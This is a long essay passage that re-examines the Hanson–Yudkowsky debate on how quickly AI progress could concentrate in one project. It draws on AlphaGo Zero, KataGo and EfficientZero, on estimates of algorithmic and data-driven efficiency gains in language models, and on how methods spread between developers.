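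AlphaGo Master matters most for this dispute because it combined the new design with human games and some hand-made features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. So most of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human knowledge. Much of the improvement came from the design. Silver and colleagues found that using a residual network, in which signals can skip layers, added over 600 points, and that merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Microsoft researchers had published the residual network in 2015.

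DeepMind also directly tested the value of learning from human games. It trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves, and this network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did. But the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained program within its first day of training.

### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the result

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called the result evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded all the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries and taught to children from an early age, and had got a stronger player. He understood Hanson to argue that a single laboratory should not get far ahead, because fitting AI to any particular field takes many components that other firms develop and sell. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, the reason was Google's chips,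 DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both.

Yudkowsky also pointed to how fast the programs improved. In two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program redesigning itself. He admitted that he had not predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms put lists in order faster than any clerk, and linear regression often predicts better than an expert. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool and deserved praise, but he doubted it was close to the last one needed. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he thought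 the details of the combination matter more than the overall design.

Hanson had made a similar argument the year before, when Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's victories as confirmation of his own 2008 position. In a conversation that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) summarised, Hanson said that the brain seems to consist of many different modules and that a single task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them.

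Hanson was right that success at one game is weak evidence of how complicated a broadly able system has to be. He said the evidence to look for was how complicated the strongest broad systems turn out to be. A reader who leaned towards his view added that they would change their mind if they saw a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided much of that record, because their basic design has stayed fairly simple, though the numbers they learn are extremely complicated. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates now looks weaker than his caution about Go.

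### A program that improved in small steps

A commenter on Hanson's 2016 discussion brought up Arimaa, a game that the computer engineer Omar Syed invented to be hard for computers. A player can take up to four steps in a turn, so each turn has about 17,000 possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. David Wu's program Sharp beat three strong human players in 2015, winning seven games and losing two.

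Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, reports that Sharp gained about 400 rating points in its last year, enough to beat its older self ten times out of eleven. He gives figures for four of the changes:

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Generating the most promising tactical moves directly | 80 |
| Placing pieces near the enemy pieces they can best attack | nearly 80 |
| Not crowding strong pieces together | about 35 |
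| Allowing for last-minute attacks that make other advantages irrelevant | about 15 |

That comes to roughly 210 points. The rest came from faster code and many smaller refinements, although gains measured one at a time may not add up exactly. Wu wrote thousands of lines of code by hand to evaluate positions, and used thousands of expert games to learn which moves to consider first.

No single change on Wu's list accounted for more than about a fifth of the year's gain, which fits Hanson's view of how software improves. However, the gain came from one man's work, not an industry's. Wu also told Harvard's engineering school that one lucky experiment that year had led to a huge improvement. Each of the two changes to AlphaGo's network produced several times the gain of anything on Wu's list, which suggests that how lumpy progress is depends a lot on the method a field is using at the time.

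### How soon others caught up

Another commenter in 2016 asked readers to imagine that AlphaGo designed houses. The commenter argued that DeepMind could not charge much for it, because nobody would pay more than the cost of building their own program. What happened after AlphaGo Zero is a fair test of that argument.

DeepMind had published its method, but Tian complained in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that there was "no code, no model". Tian's team at Facebook started work in January 2018. In April its program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had no time limit. Facebook released the code and the trained network on 2 May, about six and a half months after DeepMind's paper.

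By then Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Leela Zero was already using computing time donated by volunteers to repeat the training. Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat it by 980 games to 18, but ELF OpenGo's networks were public, and Leela Zero's volunteers added data from them to their own training. The Chinese company Tencent also released a strong program, PhoenixGo. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that anyone could download its trained network.

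Copying took a lot of computing at first. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a later, cleaner run on 2,000 GPUs that passed human level in nine days. Its best network took about 74 years of GPU time. Then Wu, who had written Sharp, created the Go program KataGo while working at Jane Street, which had hosted the 2011 debate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the computing.

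Wu removed his improvements one at a time and measured how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Searching briefly on most moves and thoroughly on a few, to finish more games | 1.37 |
| Trying unusual moves without learning to imitate the bad ones | 1.25 |
| Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 |
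| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Supplying some Go knowledge by hand | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, these speedups make training about nine times faster. Wu thinks the true figure is higher, because some of the techniques were still becoming more useful when his short tests ended. He attributes part of the remaining difference to better engineering.

The last row counts against the view that human Go knowledge had become worthless. A few hand-written features still cut Wu's computing by about a third. They include help with ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn to read in their first weeks. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

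The copies support Yudkowsky on how simple the method was and Hanson on who would benefit. DeepMind was about 15 months ahead of the first public program with a comparable record, counting from AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins against professionals in January 2017, or about half that counting from the AlphaGo Zero paper. These figures may understate DeepMind's lead, because it never released AlphaGo Zero for others to play against, and Tian and colleagues compared their program only with DeepMind's smaller networks. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, so it was not trying to stay ahead.

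### Why Go is a special case

AlphaGo Zero still needed content, but it made its own by playing 4.9 million games against itself, each with a correct result attached. It could do this because the rules of Go determine exactly which moves are legal, what the board looks like afterwards and who has won. A computer can apply these rules millions of times at almost no cost beyond its chips. Playing itself also meant that the program always had an opponent at the right level.

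AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a human player gets. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that someone who played two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000. AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many in three days. Others replied that people also learn from problems and discussion, which makes the comparison rough, but human players clearly learn much more from each game. A method that needs millions of attempts loses most of its advantage where practice is slow or expensive.

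The method did carry over to other games. One commenter on the same post doubted that a neural network would help in chess, and suggested that the best size for one might be zero. Less than two months later, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described AlphaZero, which used nearly the same program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But all three games have exact rules, and both players can see the whole position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that even among such games, the techniques that made KataGo efficient may not suit chess equally well.

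Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo. They beat it by steering games into positions that it misjudged and had rarely reached in ordinary play.

Mathematics with computer-checked proofs comes closest to Go among tasks that matter outside games. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike Go, though, mathematics has no opponent to keep the difficulty right. A system that cannot yet prove any version of a theorem has only failures to learn from, so its developers need a supply of easier problems. Lean also checks only whether a proof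 is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

Programming shares much of this advantage, because a computer can run a program and test it, but the tests are less reliable than the rules of Go. If they check only whether a sorting program handles ten particular lists, a system can pass by storing the ten answers. AI research is partly checkable too, since an experiment shows whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but each experiment may take a lot of computation.

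Many other tasks have no such check. A company learns whether its strategy worked after several years, and it can't go back and try another under the same conditions. A doctor can't give one patient a million different treatments. A system can't learn when a particular person was born through practice alone. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted, everything a Go player needs is on the board, but people learn most of what they know about China from other people.

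Where answers can be checked, a developer with enough chips can produce its own content and needs less of what others share. This weakens Hanson's argument against one project getting far ahead. But any rival with similar chips can produce its own content too once it knows the method, as the Go programs showed.

### The argument over EfficientZero

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument about EfficientZero with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to advance quickly but without sudden jumps. EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero, learned simple Atari games from about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had already learned such games without being given their rules, by predicting rewards and which moves would work. EfficientZero also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, which gave it much more information to learn from at each step.

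Yudkowsky said that if the result held up, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time. DeepMind had put substantial effort into this kind of system, and outsiders had beaten it by a wide margin. By one estimate, an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

Christiano answered that the previous record on this test belonged to SPR, a method from a small academic group, rather than to MuZero, and that simply combining SPR with MuZero's search would already have beaten it. He guessed that efficiency had improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He also thought few people were trying hard to build programs that learn Atari games in two hours, because nobody could make much money from it. His forecast of steady progress was about fields where many people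 compete for large rewards.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on the most powerful AI coming from a crowded field. Christiano agreed that it did. He expected any line of research close to transforming the world to have attracted far more work than language models had in 2021. He said a major application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

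Christiano had the stronger argument about EfficientZero, since a fourfold gain on a little-studied test is weak evidence of what happens when billions of dollars are at stake. His broader forecast has also done well so far, because the most capable systems since then have come from work on language models, the most heavily funded part of the field. However, Yudkowsky was worried about a step that nobody has taken yet.

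## Where the gains in language models have come from

DeepMind and Wu could measure how much each change improved a Go program. This is harder with language models, because their developers have improved the design and data and increased the compute all at once.

### How researchers divide up progress

Researchers usually begin by separating compute from everything else, using a quantity called effective compute:

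effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is how many times more compute an older method would need to produce an equally good model. Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 100 units of compute and can train an equally good one this year with 25. The developer's efficiency factor has risen from 1 to 4. If it now uses 300 units to train a new model, the effective compute is 1,200 units, the amount last year's method would need to match that model. Effective compute has grown twelvefold because the developer used three times as much compute and became four times as efficient.

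gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam. From models like these, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, worked out that the compute needed for a given score on this exam had fallen by a factor of two to five each year.

The usual name for this fall, "algorithmic progress", is misleading because the efficiency factor covers every reason why newer models do better than their compute alone would predict. Suppose the developer in the example had kept the same network and learning rule but removed spam from its training data and added textbooks. If that had cut the compute it needed from 100 units to 25, the calculation would show the same fourfold gain in "algorithms", although only the content had changed.

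Distillation can also inflate the factor. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if one ignores the compute used to train the teacher. So a high rate of algorithmic progress supports neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky until someone works out what the remainder contains.

### How fast efficiency has improved

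One early measurement used image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a network that won a well-known contest in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Most discussions of the gains in language models start from a 2024 study by Epoch AI. Epoch fitted a statistical formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, and by about 22,000 over the whole period.

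Anson Ho, who led that study, has since listed its weaknesses for Epoch AI. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical formula can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. Ho says the true rate might be up to nine times slower than his study found.

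Two estimates from 2025 seemed to confirm the original figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and researchers at MIT estimated about threefold from the falling price of using models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argued that the agreement is a coincidence. The MIT figure measures the falling cost of running finished models, which he thinks is mainly due to developers distilling large models into small ones.

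Byrnes suspected that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys many more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and all of them run at 40% until its engineers get them back to 60%. That work is useful, but anyone who records it as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, and also counts the new chips at full value as extra compute, has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, admitted that it felt strange to lecture Amodei on this.

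Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used this formula:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's score on the common scale, and F is the compute used to train it. k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of everything else. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

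The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so by this estimate slightly more than half the progress came from better methods and data. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which accounts for most of the rest.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. After also accounting for statistical error, Ho and colleagues could not rule out any figure from no gain to fiftyfold.

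Estimates also depend on which models one starts from. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure, but a commenter objected that most of it came from two starting models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so others could later match these models with far less. This helps show how fast a laggard can catch up, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

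Ho's best guess is a gain of about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is shoddy, as he says, but nearly all of it points to large gains.

The companies know much more about their own training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in ability. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, less than five times Byrnes's figure for the 2023 model GPT-4. The newer models can do so much more than GPT-4 that a fivefold increase in training compute cannot explain most of the difference.

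Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can depend heavily on compute even if its final training runs are fairly small, because the size of a run doesn't include the compute used in the experiments that came before it.

### Why the transformer's advantage grew

Gains of sixfold or tenfold a year are hard to reconcile with how little the designs of language models have changed. Ho compared OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are transformers that learned by predicting text.

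Gundlach and colleagues looked for the explanation by building a small modern transformer, replacing one part at a time with an older or simpler version, and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. The parts included the way the network represents the order of words, the step that keeps its internal numbers from growing too large, and the rule that adjusts its weights after each error.

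Most of these improvements were worth less than a factor of 1.5, and none was worth much more than 2. Their gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains together, including the gain from switching to a transformer, they got a factor of 21.7. When they tested all the changes at once, the gain was 7.9.

They then tested whether the gains depend on scale by comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and must store everything it may need later in a memory of fixed size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

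The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widens because the transformer makes better use of each increase in compute. Suppose each further step in accuracy requires multiplying compute by five with a transformer and by ten with an LSTM. If the LSTM needs 8 times as much compute as the transformer at the start, it needs 16 times as much after one step, 32 after two and 64 after three, even if nobody improves the transformer. An innovation whose advantage grows with compute in this way is called scale-dependent.

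By contrast, the smaller improvements together made the transformer more efficient by about the same factor at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tried. They compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the main changes researchers had made since 2017.

They identified one other scale-dependent change, the correction of a mistake. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more compute to put most of it into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. For a developer with ten times as much compute, the old advice called for a network about five times larger and about twice as much text, while the new advice called for roughly three times as much of each. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with the size of the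 run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on their logarithms, which means two tenfold gains would count equally. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's 22,000. Better data or the many small changes that nobody tested might explain the difference.

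These results imply that a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of transformers with the same design but more compute each year would rise about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from the transformer, introduced in 2017, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with compute.

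The distortion is smaller if a company compares this year's methods with last year's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company had tested the new methods at the old scale, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain. The larger training run inflates the figure, but most of the gain would have appeared without it.

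The 352-fold gain is the least reliable number in the table. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ calculations to the compute of 2023, which was about 100,000 times greater, so a small error in the slope would change the result a great deal. Hardly anyone has tried to optimize very large LSTMs, so a well-tuned one might also do better than expected. But even at the compute levels of 2017, estimates of the transformer's advantage run from about 20-fold to 77-fold, far more than for any other design change. It is safe to call the transformer the largest design advance of the period, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

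This finding weakens the case for the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a project limited to 10¹⁶ calculations, all the algorithmic progress they studied would increase efficiency by perhaps a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. A small team might also fail to recognise an insight whose benefits depend on scale, since it could look like a minor improvement or even a step backwards in small tests.

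### The case for better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. His best example is Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released that year. The Qwen3 models are far better than Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023, though the two families have almost identical designs and training setups. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models.

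Millidge compares Llama 2 and Qwen3 to two equally gifted children taking an exam, where Qwen3 is the child who has been coached for it since birth. The uncoached child may know plenty of other things. Similarly, Llama 2 probably contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that.

He also points to what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training examples, each had annual revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly from large AI developers. Doctors and other specialists write questions for them and show how they would reason through the answers. Millidge likens this to the era of expert systems, except that the experts now provide examples instead of rules.

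*Large language models are general but not that general* describes the same kind of work. When a leading developer wants its model to do well in one programming language or one area of finance, its researchers may have to laboriously find or generate data for that subject. This is very close to Hanson's picture of progress.

Millidge relied on his experience in the field and did not measure the effect. His main example also does not separate the effect of data from that of compute, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on only 2 trillion. Ho objected that some estimates of algorithmic progress exclude distilled models and synthetic data (text written by AI) and still show very fast progress. Ho also noted, however, that models had recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that, but a scale-dependent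 design cannot, since its advantage grows only when compute does.

### Experiments that change only the data

Millidge suggested settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using published designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest design came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo-2, a model by the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the newest, its makers collected text from across the web and trained a program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

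With 10¹⁹ calculations per model, Patel and Han found these gains in efficiency:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Only the design and training method | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Better data therefore gave about three times the gain of better design. This does not conflict with the results for the transformer. The comparison started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so left out the largest change in design.

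Newer data was not always better. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older web pages from Reddit. The test was mainly fairly easy multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and patents are little help with those. A test of programming or law might have ranked the datasets differently.

The models were also tiny, with even the largest training runs using only about one two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. Junk in the training data does more harm to small models because they have little capacity. Large models can tolerate it, and filtering too strictly may leave so little text that they have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better designs may be stability rather than efficiency. Many of them keep very large training runs from breaking down, which tests on small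 models cannot show.

In 2024, Jeffrey Li and colleagues compared datasets at a larger scale, using between 10²⁰ and 10²² calculations. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li's team reported a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Careful data selection can make a big difference even at that scale, although most earlier attempts achieved much less.

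Byrnes had reached a similar division by a rougher route. His example was nanochat, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote so that people could train a small language model cheaply. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggested how this 600-fold saving might break down:

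| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5-fold |

He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they are only a plausible story. But he published them seven months before Patel and Han's experiment, and his guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are not far from their 12 and 3.7.

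Byrnes thinks that making better use of chips can yield only limited gains, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. He treats two other kinds of progress separately because he cannot express them as savings. One is techniques that let a model handle very long documents. The other includes changes that give models new abilities, such as working with images or using tools.

Amodei describes progress inside leading companies quite differently. He wrote that every such company regularly finds improvements, most of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold and a few of about 10-fold. Ten 1.2-fold improvements would multiply to about 6-fold if they did not overlap. If Amodei is right, tests of published methods miss many gains that companies have not disclosed, which would make progress less lumpy than Gundlach and colleagues' table suggests.

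### Training by trial and error

These experiments all concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, the kind of trial and error by which AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek's R1 learned. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, and the score combines its results on many tests after all its training:

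| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Pretraining explains almost none of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

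Reasoning models also sped up overall progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. By another Epoch estimate, the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it made the models much more expensive to run.

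Like the transformer, training models by trial and error was a simple, general idea with a large effect, which favours Yudkowsky's view of how progress happens. But it also gave developers a reason to collect enormous amounts of new content, because the models need tasks to practise on. Companies have spent billions of dollars on data, which now includes practice environments such as working copies of shopping and travel websites, where a model can learn to place an order or book a room.

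Pretraining has also kept improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own projects. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute, a new design or better training data could each have caused this, and the loss figures alone cannot show which did.

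### What Hanson and Yudkowsky can each claim

The transformer counts in favor of Yudkowsky's view. By the best available estimate, this one change to the general design of language models was worth more than all the other measured design improvements combined. Hanson expected progress in software to come from many small improvements, but the small improvements to language model design that researchers have tested add up to surprisingly little.

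The transformer did not put its inventors far ahead. Google published it in 2017, before anyone knew how valuable it would become, and most of its benefit came later, as several companies trained ever larger models. When an insight becomes valuable only after years of growing investment, rivals have plenty of time to adopt it. To hold such an advantage, a project would have to recognise the insight's importance early, keep it secret and have enough compute to exploit it alone.

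Later progress favors Hanson's view that AI advances by accumulating content. Since 2019, better data has probably improved the efficiency of pretraining more than better design has, at least in small models, and many people contributed to this through separate pieces of work. But this supports his conclusion that rivals will stay close together only if those rivals can get similar data.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson put compute at the centre of his argument in 2008. Yudkowsky thought the right design could run on a desktop computer, and Hanson wrote mostly about content and how firms share it. Yet compute helped determine how useful the most important design insight was, and made it possible to train on most of the text online. Compute is also easier to keep from rivals than an idea or a dataset, because two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time.

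## What spreads between AI developers and what stays private

A better design or dataset gives its owner a lasting lead only if rivals cannot get it too. Hanson expected that they usually could, partly because of earlier shifts to new, faster kinds of growth. He argued that being first had given a smaller advantage with each shift, as people became better at copying one another.

### The first humans, farmers and factories

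Hanson gave his figures in a 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *History of Transition Inequality*. The first modern humans gained almost everything, since later waves of people leaving Africa displaced nearly all the earlier ones. The first farmers gained less. Hanson wrote that in Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied about 20 to 50% of the later population, and the rest came from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Industrial Western Europe gained still less. He estimated that it had 18% of the world's people in 1500 and doubted that more than half of people today descend from it. He concluded that being first had raised its share of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

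Hanson, in one of the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, attributed the smaller gains from farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because competitors shared more standards.

Genetic research supports his claim about the first humans. People outside Africa have only a small share of Neanderthal ancestry, and *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* reports about 2.9% in two of the oldest modern human genomes from Europe.

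His farming figures are too low. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, cite ancient DNA showing that farmers from Anatolia supplied more than 75% of the ancestry of people across Neolithic Europe. They simulated farmers and hunter-gatherers who moved, had children and learned from one another. The simulation matched both the DNA and the speed at which farming spread, about a kilometre a year, only when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer to farming each year.

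Bantu-speaking migrants carried farming across much of southern Africa. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* attributes to them 97% of the ancestry of the people sampled in Mozambique and 99% in Cabinda, a part of Angola. Bali is harder to check because Xu, Wiradnyana and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the west-east genetic division in Indonesia using ancient genomes*, give no separate figure for the island. They do describe western Indonesians as mostly of East Asian-derived ancestry, which fits a large migration of farmers.

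In some places, local hunter-gatherers did copy farming. In central Anatolia, close to where farming began, the first farmers got about 80 to 90% of their ancestry from local hunter-gatherers, according to *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*. Farther away, in central Europe, mixing increased only after farmers had settled in an area, according to Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*. The increase continued for perhaps 70 generations, though that estimate is very rough.

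Hanson's ordering still holds, but farming looks much more like a takeover than he thought. Hunter-gatherers were able to copy farming, since they had the same brains as farmers and in some regions lived near them for many centuries, but most did so too slowly while the farmers multiplied. Being able to copy a leader likewise gives AI developers little protection unless they can do it quickly relative to the leader's growth.

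The industrial figure also needs correcting. The limit is a factor of 2.8 by Hanson's own numbers, and almost four if Western Europe had closer to 13% of the world's people in 1500, as a standard set of historical estimates suggests. Counting descendants is a poor measure anyway. A commenter objected that what matters is inequality of power, and by 1914 European states and their former colonies controlled most of the world's land. Hanson did acknowledge that Western Europe had gained more in income than in population.

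Britain failed to keep its textile methods to itself, even though it banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting the machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to America and rebuilt the machinery largely from memory. His mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton by the end of 1790, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the original machine.

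Hanson had another explanation for why latecomers to industry fared better than latecomers to farming. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output and concluded that farming had replaced hunting, whereas industry had complemented farming. Farms took land from hunters, but factory towns bought food and wool from farmers, who shared in the towns' growth. He included this kind of dependence in his 2008 list of what keeps competitors close, because when firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers also gain from its success.

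### Papers, open models and people who change jobs

Papers can spread an idea within months. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a way to train a model by trial and error with less computing power. The method compares the model's attempts at the same problem with one another, so the developer does not need a second network to evaluate them. By September Alibaba had used it for its own mathematics models.

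Companies decide what to publish and when. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. If rivals then need another six months to use an idea, they start using it a year after the paper was ready.

An open-weight release has no such delay, because anyone can run the model the same day. DeepSeek published R1 with an account of how it trained the model. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Full-scale copies took longer, and most open-weight releases leave out the training data. Developers who sell access to a closed model still expose it to distillation.

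Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. Several founded companies, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, where he worked on its first reasoning model. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so an engineer can move directly from one laboratory to a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff to such agreements for up to a year while continuing to pay them. The length of the restriction is a rough sign of how long the company thinks their knowledge stays valuable.

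Engineers who change companies spread architecture better than they spread content. They can remember a training method and which experiments failed, and knowing about the failures may save the next employer months, but they can't remember a billion lines of training data.

Some people leave an AI developer to supply content to others. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, Li Kuan trained models and prepared training material on Alibaba's Qwen team before founding the data company UniPat. In September 2026, when UniPat was less than a year old, it was reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. The article puts China's boom in data companies about half a year behind Silicon Valley's.

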